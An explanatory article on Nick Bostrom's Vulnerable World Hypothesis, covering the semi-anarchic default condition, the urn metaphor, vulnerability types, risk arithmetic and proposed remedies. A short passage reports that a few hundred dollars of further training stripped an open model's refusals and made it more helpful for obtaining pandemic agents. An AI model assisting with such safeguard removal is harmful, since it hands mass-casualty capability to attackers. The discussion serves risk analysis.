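# The semi-anarchic default condition in Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

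## What is the semi-anarchic default condition?

The semi-anarchic default condition is a name for the present world order, in which states cannot reliably stop a person from carrying out a forbidden act, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in his paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, November 2019). His vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is that if invention continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely for as long as the world stays in this condition.

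### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. It need not be a machine, since Bostrom also counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technologies. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white and none of them black, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He grants that some local populations, such as the Easter Islanders, may have helped to ruin themselves by cutting down their forests, and that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them. The picture is worrying because, as Bostrom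 puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent."

The urn metaphor is misleading if taken literally. In the standard urn model, each draw is random and independent of the others. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that if draws were independent, no invention could make another safer, which conflicts with Bostrom's own view that the world could escape the danger. The essay instead treats the colors as changeable. Bostrom himself modifies the metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their color, tying some together with elastic bands, and replacing the single hand with a throng of "scuffling prospectors". He also describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A period of danger begins with a discovery and ends when affordable protection arrives or humanity loses the ability to build the technology. The color of a ball therefore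 depends on what humanity has already drawn and on the kind of world the ball emerges into.

Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might be like. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

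Szilard would have tried secrecy first. Few physicists would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics would bring the discovery within reach of any inventive science student. So he would enlist Albert Einstein, as he did in fact, and they would persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear research outside secure government laboratories. The government could not explain the ban without revealing the secret. Professors and doctoral students shut out of their own field would speculate about the reason, and some who guessed right would tell their friends. An opponent of the ban would publish the secret, a disgruntled employee would leak it, and a spy would report it home. Even if none of this happened, physicists abroad would discover the same thing themselves.

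The remaining option is to confiscate the materials, but no civilization can do without metal. The authorities could ban glass, but broken panes would litter the landscape for years, and people would hide batteries before the police came for them. The political will for such measures would probably appear after a few cities had been destroyed, and by then nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would be destroying others. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and face execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from what is left, but the knowledge of how to make one survives for whoever rebuilds.

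Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives a reason to take this story seriously even though physics has ruled it out. Nielsen calculates that a kiloton of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost on the order of $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Energy is therefore not what makes nuclear weapons expensive, and nobody could have known before the physics was worked out whether there was a cheap way to build them. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, but a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight, and the burning magnesium would free more oxygen from the air as the fire spread. Nielsen admits that he has made only basic checks on the chemistry. His examples support the modest claim that a civilization can be one discovery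 away from ruin without suspecting it, though they do not show that Earth is in that position.

### The hypothesis and the three features

Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic default condition by three features: limited capacity for preventive policing, limited capacity for global governance, and diverse motivations. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits" this condition.

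By Bostrom's standard, a state has enough policing power only if it can watch and intercept people in real time so well that certain crimes become "virtually impossible" for any individual or small group on its territory. Catching offenders afterwards, however efficiently, does not count. Bostrom has in mind above all acts that more than 99 per cent of the population very strongly disfavor, such as blowing up a city, so a state could in principle meet the standard and still be unable to enforce an unpopular tax.

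Bostrom argues that global governance lacks a reliable mechanism for solving common problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved. States do solve some of these problems, and he cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that dealt with the depletion of the ozone layer. His evidence for the lack of a reliable mechanism is nuclear disarmament. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could annihilate them. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have cut the risk substantially and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions. For the purposes of the VWH, the mechanism could be a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution instead of a treaty organization.

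Diverse motivations concern the actors rather than what institutions can do. Individuals and states have a "wide and recognizably human" range of motives. Many act to a substantial degree from perceived self-interest, which for Bostrom includes money, power, status, comfort and convenience. A few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Both groups matter because some of the vulnerabilities he describes depend on the few and others on ordinary self-interest.

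Nielsen finds it interesting, and somewhat problematic, that this definition relies on the absence of policing and governance. He adds that words like "governance" might have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans. That is a fair objection to the VWH as a law about every possible civilization, but it does little to weaken the claim about ours. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that all three features become relevant only after somebody has invented the dangerous technology, though one would expect "semi-anarchic" to cover the disorderly process of invention as well. His objection applies more to the way Bostrom tells the bomb story than to the definition, since a state able to intercept forbidden acts could also intercept forbidden experiments, and Bostrom lists the regulation of "development races" among the tasks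 of adequate global governance.

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states, a condition compatible with a good deal of order. Bostrom distinguishes his concept from this one in a note, where he treats anarchy as a matter of degree and tries to stay neutral between the field's rival schools. More importantly, his concept covers anarchy "at the bottom" as well as "at the top". Many states try to prevent murder and rape within their borders, but even well-run ones don't fully succeed. Societies survive this because one murderer can kill only so many people. With far more destructive means in private hands, the same imperfect control could have vastly larger consequences.

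Ending anarchy among states would therefore not be enough, because a world government with ordinary police forces would still be unable to control individuals reliably. Conversely, states that each watched their citizens perfectly could still go to war with one another.

### How bad is devastation?

For Bostrom, an event counts as civilizational devastation if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of humanity, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, it is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. Recorded history has no economic collapse on this scale. The Great Depression reduced world output by at most about 15 per cent, by the estimate Bostrom cites, and the world recovered most of the loss within a few years.

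Bostrom uses the name x-VWH for a version of the hypothesis that concerns extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He chose a lower bar for the main version because he wants it to inform whether staying in the semi-anarchic default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Catastrophes short of extinction could be enough to outweigh them. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, and someone attached to national sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

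The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also departs somewhat from the urn metaphor, in which a black ball *destroys* a civilization. Most people would survive a disaster that killed 15 per cent of the population. Bostrom uses both "destroyed" and "devastated" without much comment, though his definition supports only the weaker word. He concedes that the case for fearing technology more than natural disasters is less clear-cut at this threshold than it would be for existential catastrophe.

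### The word "sufficiently"

The hypothesis makes an exception for a civilization that "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic default condition, and one reading of that phrase makes the hypothesis circular. Bostrom calls the world stabilized against a vulnerability if it has left the condition in a way that keeps the vulnerability from ending in catastrophe, and he says that the changes required depend on the case. If "sufficiently exits" means only "exits far enough to prevent devastation", the hypothesis reduces to the claim that devastation is extremely likely unless the world changes enough to make it unlikely. That claim is as true of harmless technologies as it is of nuclear weapons. Any civilization that survived its own inventions would turn out, in hindsight, to have exited sufficiently, so nothing could count against the VWH.

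The three features largely rule out this reading, because Bostrom states them without mentioning survival. Anyone can ask today whether states can intercept a lone attacker, whether any mechanism binds the great powers on security, and how human motives are spread, without knowing which technologies are left in the urn. A world could therefore survive without exiting the condition. In the bomb story, a cheap way of stopping nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage would remove the vulnerability without changing policing, diplomacy or human nature. If such protection always arrived in time, the hypothesis would be false. A world could also exit in part and still perish, since perfect domestic surveillance does not by itself stop two nuclear powers from attacking each other.

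The features of the semi-anarchic default condition all come in degrees, with no set point at which a world has sufficiently exited it. Even the definition of limited policing contains the phrase "sufficiently reliable". A world might introduce background checks in some biology laboratories, restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, and then survive a dangerous discovery in biology. If a defender of the hypothesis decides after the event that this world had sufficiently exited, the argument becomes circular again. Bostrom's looser statement of the VWH could avoid this problem because it refers to "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of policing, governance or both. If that phrase sets the minimum, modest reforms do not amount to an exit, and a civilization that survived every invention with modest reforms alone would refute the hypothesis.

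States might build a system of intensive surveillance in advance and keep it on standby, but it is unsettled whether this would take a civilization out of the semi-anarchic default condition. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that a civilization with this capacity "would have exited one of the dimensions" of the condition, which makes exit depend on what states can do. In 2021 Bostrom and van der Merwe restated the hypothesis in the *Aeon* article *How vulnerable is the world?*, where they wrote only that such a civilization would have "moved closer to stability".

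The first condition, that technological development continues, is also imprecise, and Ćirković calls it intrinsically ambiguous. If humanity learned to recognize black balls and left them in the urn, technology could keep developing without causing devastation, even if humanity never exited the semi-anarchic default condition. The hypothesis therefore needs Bostrom's stronger assumption that continued research will eventually reach a black ball if there is one.

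### An open question with a long history

Bostrom regards the truth of the VWH as an open question, but adds that on the available evidence it would seem unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". Someone who thought the hypothesis somewhat less likely than not could share this position. The economist Robin Hanson noted Bostrom's restraint in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 reply to the working paper, and remarked that many people in the technology world were making the bolder claim that the world was becoming more vulnerable. Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the escape clause leaves ways out. Bostrom does not judge whether those would be worth taking, all things considered.

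Someone can reject the VWH and still think the world is dangerous. A one-in-three chance that a future technology would cause devastation falls short of "extremely likely", but it would still be a serious danger. Nielsen describes an opposite "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He treats the range of positions between the two hypotheses as a continuum.

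It is hard to find evidence of where the real world falls on that continuum. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, no one can settle the question statistically until humanity draws a black ball or empties the urn. Nielsen agrees that the VWH is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He notes that even a cheap invention that wiped everyone out would not prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He still thinks that knowledge can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and that fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, all hard to predict, should give people pause.

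The worry is much older than Bostrom's paper. LessWrong's reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* identifies an early expression of it in a speech by the philosopher Bertrand Russell to the House of Lords. Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament, dates the debate to 28 November, less than four months after Hiroshima. Russell asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction". He was speaking of atomic war, and his remedy was to abolish war altogether. The entry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that Russell focused so narrowly because nuclear power was then the only known technology that could have caused an existential catastrophe. It also lists later related works, including Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) and pieces from 2016 by the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrej Karpathy. Nielsen also credits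 many earlier authors with the idea, but knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

Bostrom first circulated that analysis as a working paper in 2018, and Xiaohu Zhu translated version 3.15 into Chinese as *弱势世界假设*. In their 2021 *Aeon* essay, Bostrom and van der Merwe repeat the remark about an open question, but they describe three kinds of black ball where the 2019 paper has four types of vulnerability, leaving out the accident that nobody foresaw. They also define effective global governance as a world order with a single decision-making entity, a "singleton". This sounds stricter than the 2019 paper's "reliable mechanism", although they allow that a highly robust system of cooperation between states would qualify.

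## Why would a dangerous invention devastate a world in this condition?

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, three of which depend on a weakness in the semi-anarchic default condition. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization, because no state can intercept everyone who tries. In a Type-2a vulnerability, states or other powerful actors have ordinary reasons to use a devastating technology, and nothing reliably enforces an agreement not to use it. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. The exception is Type-0, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and people cause the devastation by accident.

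### The arithmetic of easy destruction

"Easy nukes" is the model for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Almost nobody would blow up a city, but Bostrom thinks any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to, for instance out of hatred, revenge or delusion. These small chances add up when enough people have the means. Suppose *n* people can each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so. The chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

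| People able to act | *p* = 1 in a million | *p* = 1 in 100 million | *p* = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 10% | 1% |
| 8 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

If *p* is a chance per year, time matters as much as the number of people. Ten thousand able people then produce a 1 per cent risk in one year but a 63 per cent risk over a century. The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. The more scientists know a dangerous secret, the more likely one of them is to publish it, perhaps for good reasons.

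The formula holds only if people decide independently, which is unrealistic after the first attack. Bostrom expects an attack to give other people the idea, which would raise *p*. It would also frighten governments into restricting materials and watching suspects, which would lower *n*.

A single attack devastates civilization only if the technology is destructive enough. Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios in which a semi-skilled team of five has to work for a year. In "moderately easy nukes", the team produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, while in "moderately easy bio-doom" it produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. If twenty teams succeeded and each bomb killed 50,000 people, the bombs would kill a million people, less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion deaths that count as devastation. With the biological agent, one successful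 team would be enough. Bostrom judges that bio-doom would probably destroy civilization within a few years, whereas most cities might escape moderately easy nukes.

In "easy nukes," one person with a homemade hydrogen bomb could not devastate civilization, but hundreds of people might, even without coordinating. If each attack killed a million people, reaching the threshold would take 1,200 attacks. With *p* at one in a million, a billion people able to attack would produce about 1,000 attacks, give or take a few dozen, and the world would almost certainly stay below the threshold. Two billion would produce about 2,000 attacks and almost certainly exceed it. So when devastation requires many separate attacks, a fairly modest spread of the technology can take it from very unlikely to nearly certain.

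### How large is the apocalyptic residual?

Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. He does not derive the figure. In a world of about eight billion people, one in a million is about 8,000 people, who would each have to kill an average of 150,000 others to reach the threshold. If the true figure were one in 100 million, there would be only 80 such people. If each destroyed a city and killed a million people, the loss would be unprecedented, but at about 1 per cent of humanity it would fall well short of the threshold. The economic collapse might still meet Bostrom's other criterion, the halving of world GDP. The size of the residual therefore matters a great deal for "easy nukes", but hardly at all for a pathogen that anyone could make and that needed only one release, because 80 willing people would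 be more than enough.

Bostrom's evidence for the apocalyptic residual is indirect. He points to malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down vital city services to extort money, and others who seem to act from ideology or curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons. He also cites Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

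Nielsen (2025) describes the cult in more detail in *ASI existential risk*. Aum began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and in their twenties and thirties, including some with scientific training. It predicted an apocalypse that only its members would survive. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders began trying to cause that apocalypse. Police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, by one historian's estimate, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Most members knew nothing of the weapons programs. Aum is good evidence that people who want to end the world can have money and technical skill. It does not show how common such people are, because nobody knows how many of the recruits would have gone through with it.

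There may be fewer dangerous people than Bostrom expects. Terrorists often have limited aims, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less well connected, and they may not be competent enough to cause a catastrophe. It already seems possible to do enormous harm, yet nobody has caused a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom describes. Perhaps causing one is harder than it looks, or would-be attackers are inept, or existing precautions work better than people assume.

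This record is weaker evidence than it seems. If only 10,000 people have ever been able to cause such a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, there was a 99 per cent chance that nothing would happen. Bostrom worries about what happens as the number of people with that ability grows. The record is still relevant to competence, though. If using a technology still takes a team a year of disciplined work, an estimate of how many people want destruction will overstate how many would achieve it.

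### Could such a technology exist?

This arithmetic matters only if nature permits a sufficiently easy means of destruction. Nielsen calls such a means a "recipe for ruin", a simple, immensely destructive and nearly ungovernable procedure that anyone could easily carry out. Whether people think such recipes are possible largely determines where they stand between the VWH and Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis. He finds that many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

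Nielsen accepts some of the argument that the world is friendly because, if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by chance. Billions of years of natural processes on Earth have not produced a reaction that consumes the planet. But he points out that chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the physics can look directly for the dangerous ones. No atomic bomb ever formed naturally, but physicists needed only a few years to build one once they knew what to aim for. Similarly, the inhabitants of his imagined planet with magnesium sands would be safe only until they learned some chemistry.

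Expert intuition is a poor guide to how hard a weapon is to build. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was a senior American commander in the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. The weapons designer Ted Taylor, by contrast, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude nuclear bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The bomb would still have needed plutonium, so Taylor's remark supports a narrower worry than "easy nukes", and the difficulty of obtaining that one material may provide most of the protection against such bombs.

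Whether a recipe brings ruin depends partly on the world it enters, and so does the color of a ball in the urn. Nielsen gives the example of a pathogen, whose deadliness depends partly on its hosts' immune systems. So even if somebody could list all possible inventions, the list alone would not settle whether the world is vulnerable.

### When ordinary motives are enough

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, too few for the Type-1 calculation to give an alarming risk. If each had a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of starting a nuclear war, the total risk would be about 0.0009 per cent. A Type-2a vulnerability is dangerous because the technology gives normal leaders a strong reason to attack, which makes *p* large.

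Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower could be fairly confident of retaliating after a surprise attack, chiefly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. He imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroyed other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. In that world, whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived relatively unharmed.

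Fear alone could start a war. Suppose a country loses 100 units if it is struck and 10 if it strikes first, through fallout and economic damage. A leader who thinks the enemy will attack with probability *q* expects to lose 100*q* by waiting, so striking first is the better choice once *q* exceeds 10 per cent. The enemy's leaders can make the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. If both sides can retaliate, a country that strikes first also loses 100, so it gains nothing by striking. Without this threat of retaliation, leaders who preferred peace could still end up at war, because neither side could rely on the other's promise to wait. Reliable global governance would remove the problem by making that promise enforceable.

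History has come fairly close to this scenario. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a time the United States could identify Soviet submarines individually and knew exactly where they were. Bostrom also cites an estimate that the chance of getting through the Cold War without nuclear war was below 50 per cent, though scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. He also imagines a technology that makes conquest profitable again, for instance by raising the value of land or raw materials. States would then have a motive to attack even if they were not afraid.

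Bostrom's definition of Type-2a is looser than the VWH. It requires only that powerful actors can cause devastation and "face incentives to use that ability", however weak those incentives are. A temptation that those actors nearly always resisted would fit the definition but would not make devastation extremely likely. To support the hypothesis, a Type-2a technology has to create incentives that they usually act on.

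In a Type-2b vulnerability, the devastation comes from the combined actions of many people, none of whom could cause it alone. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper, and the damage might stay hidden until it was too late. Each emitter would still have little reason to stop. If burning some fuel gains a person $100 and does $1,000 of harm spread evenly over eight billion people, their own share of the harm is about a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

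Any one state could tax or prohibit emissions on its territory. It would not need to catch every polluter in advance, because the gases accumulate slowly and a few offenders make little difference. The critical weakness is again between states, since each would prefer the others to bear the cost. Bostrom admits that such a sensitive climate would probably have prevented complex life from evolving, given how much carbon dioxide the air once held. He offers a more realistic variant in which industry finds uses for far more chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. The effects on the climate would have been severe and delayed.

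Some Type-2b cases are mainly failures within a state. In Bostrom's "runaway mob", a crowd kills everyone who refuses to join it, so joining is the safe choice for each person and the crowd keeps growing. If an invention made organized crime spread in a similar way, the harm would depend on weak policing, even though most participants had ordinary motives.

### AI as a candidate black ball

In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. He cites a model of such races that he developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds on that model and finds that a race between two countries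 is only one of several possible outcomes. If both countries think the potential harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence is great enough, self-interest leads both to pause. In other cases, both would pause if they could trust each other, or a race is the only stable outcome. Whether AI creates a Type-2a vulnerability thus depends partly on how dangerous governments think it is.

AI could also help create Type-1 vulnerabilities, and Nielsen's 2025 essay applies the VWH to this danger. He thinks the debate about whether a superintelligence would escape human control misses the more basic danger, the power it would give its users. It might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would take centuries to discover, and it would let less skilled people carry them out. In the arithmetic above, it would raise *n*. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen cites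 the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase it. But in Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from a civilization-destroying vulnerability.

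### Accidents that good government might not prevent

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed this. A later American calculation was badly wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nielsen (2026) estimates in *Which Future?* that the excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima blast, and says that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

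Bostrom asks what would have happened if the atmosphere had been flammable and the scientists had overlooked this as easily as they later overlooked the lithium. He calls this "Castle Bravissimo", but does not consider it a clean example of Type-0. If the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure, they would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A disaster would then have resulted from rivalry between states, which would make it a Type-2a case with a probabilistic harm.

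For a vulnerability to count as Type-0, the people in charge must be willing to proceed even when they are properly coordinated, because they wrongly think the benefits outweigh the risks. Bostrom's cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle accelerator starts a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but the calculation could contain a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the calculated risk is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error.

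The definition of Type-0 does not mention the semi-anarchic default condition. It requires only that a technology carry a hidden risk and that discovering it lead to devastation by default. A world with perfect policing, an effective global authority and entirely benevolent citizens could build the same accelerator after the same review. Leaving the condition might help if it led to more cautious decisions, but the definition does not imply that it would. This fits awkwardly with the VWH, which holds that the way to avoid devastation is to exit the condition.

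### Collapse without a black ball

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) proposes a fifth route to devastation. As white- and gray-ball technologies accumulate, the systems built from them come to depend on one another so heavily that a shock to one can bring down the rest, even without a malicious person or a single disastrous invention. Manheim hypothesizes that if technology develops indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will approach certainty.

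His simplest model uses the same arithmetic as the Type-1 calculation. If a system needs all its parts, and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − *F*ᵢ). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with a hundred parts has about a 63 per cent chance. A traditional family farm depended on a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbors, whereas a modern one may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers that thousands of other farms also use. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down.

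Manheim's argument that such failures could end in general collapse also requires that societies be unable to return to simpler technology, that failures be rare enough for dangerous complexity to build up between them, and that one failure either trigger others or share a cause with them. Moderate spending on safety could increase the danger by preventing the small breakdowns that would have exposed the problem. Firms are unlikely to spend enough on safety, because a bankrupt firm loses only what it owns, however much damage its failure does to everyone else. In this respect the fragile world resembles a Type-2b vulnerability.

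The model exaggerates the danger wherever systems have backups. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be, and that his hypothesis would fail if future technologies favored robustness in every critical field. His evidence shows hidden dependence in particular industries, but it does not show that collapse is inevitable. If he is right, though, proving that the urn contains no black ball would not make the world safe. He also concludes that better preventive policing and less varied motives would not reduce this risk, because the systems can fail without anyone intending harm.

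## Could the danger be met without mass surveillance or global government?

The vulnerable world hypothesis depends on continued invention and on the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom therefore considers four ways to stabilize the world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two, and his case for surveillance and global governance depends heavily on that judgment. If he has underrated either of the first two, there may be a less alarming way to meet the danger.

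### Giving up technology

Bostrom calls general technological relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". He counts ideas and institutions as technology, so relinquishment would require humanity to stop nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would never achieve most of what it could.

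Giving up particular technologies is more plausible. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for that. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and lists asbestos, DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But those products caused harm over decades, which gave governments time to act, and a black ball might cause harm too quickly for governments to respond.

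Bostrom's broader proposal is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It could help even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, because the order and timing still matter. If a new weapon carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until a defense arrives, shortening the wait from two years to one cuts the total risk from 21 per cent to 11 per cent. Bostrom also responds to scientists who excuse dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. He argues that if their work made no difference to when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time and money.

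Dangerous research is often hard to tell from protective research. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok points out that nobody developing quantum mechanics could have foreseen nuclear weapons, and that cheaper ways of making vaccines might also make pathogens easier to produce. Clumsy regulation could hold back defenses along with the dangers. A ban on laser enrichment, for example, would probably stop General Electric and Hitachi but not North Korea. Tabarrok would rather have researchers voluntarily avoid obviously dangerous work and governments fund beneficial technologies. His objection is convincing against broad bans but less so against a ban on laser enrichment, because a peaceful industry would train engineers and produce designs that could leak to weapons programs.

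### Secrecy, controls and background checks

One narrower measure is secrecy, which would leave research largely free but keep the results from people who might misuse them. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the government declassified it. Most science has no such rule, and a researcher whose paper one journal rejects as too dangerous can send it to another or post it online. When some scientists tried to hold back results on avian flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the work than publication would have. Bostrom concedes that the known cases are a biased sample, because successful suppression might leave no public trace. Even perfect secrecy would not prevent somebody else from making the same discovery.

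Controls on materials work well for plutonium but would fail for glass and batteries. The threat of punishment deters most people, but not the apocalyptic residual. One laboratory's caution helps little when careless laboratories follow it.

Screening laboratory staff could be more useful for a limited time. A new biological technique might at first require special equipment and years of training, so only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening them carefully could reduce the risk considerably until outsiders could use the technique too, and governments could use that time to prepare other defenses.

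### Changing people's motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the next easily made weapon would be, so devastation might take one attacker, ten or a thousand. He suggests treating these orders of magnitude as roughly equally likely.

His estimate follows if the number of attackers needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale starting at one. The chance that a residual of *R* people is large enough is then proportional to log *R*. Halving the residual subtracts log 2 from log *R*, so the risk falls by a fraction log 2 / log *R*. That is about 8 per cent for the 8,000 people implied by Bostrom's figure of one in a million, 10 per cent for about a thousand people, and 5 per cent for about a million. Shrinking the residual from 8,000 to 80 would only halve the risk.

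This result holds only if the scale extends to at least 8,000 attackers. Bostrom's example is a technology that lets an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. Even at the bottom of that range, 1,200 successful attackers would be enough to cause devastation, so cutting the number who remain from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent it.

Halving the residual could still delay a disaster. If one attack is enough to cause disaster, and each of 8,000 people has a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying it out in a given year, the average wait is 15 months. With 4,000 people, it is 30 months.

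Ćirković thinks such delays are worth pursuing. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant share of the residual, and that opposing them and deradicalizing their followers and victims would shrink the residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The novel makes it believable that a victim could turn destructive, but it is not evidence of how many do.

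Changing motives looks more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few governments would have to become more peaceful. Bostrom says "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

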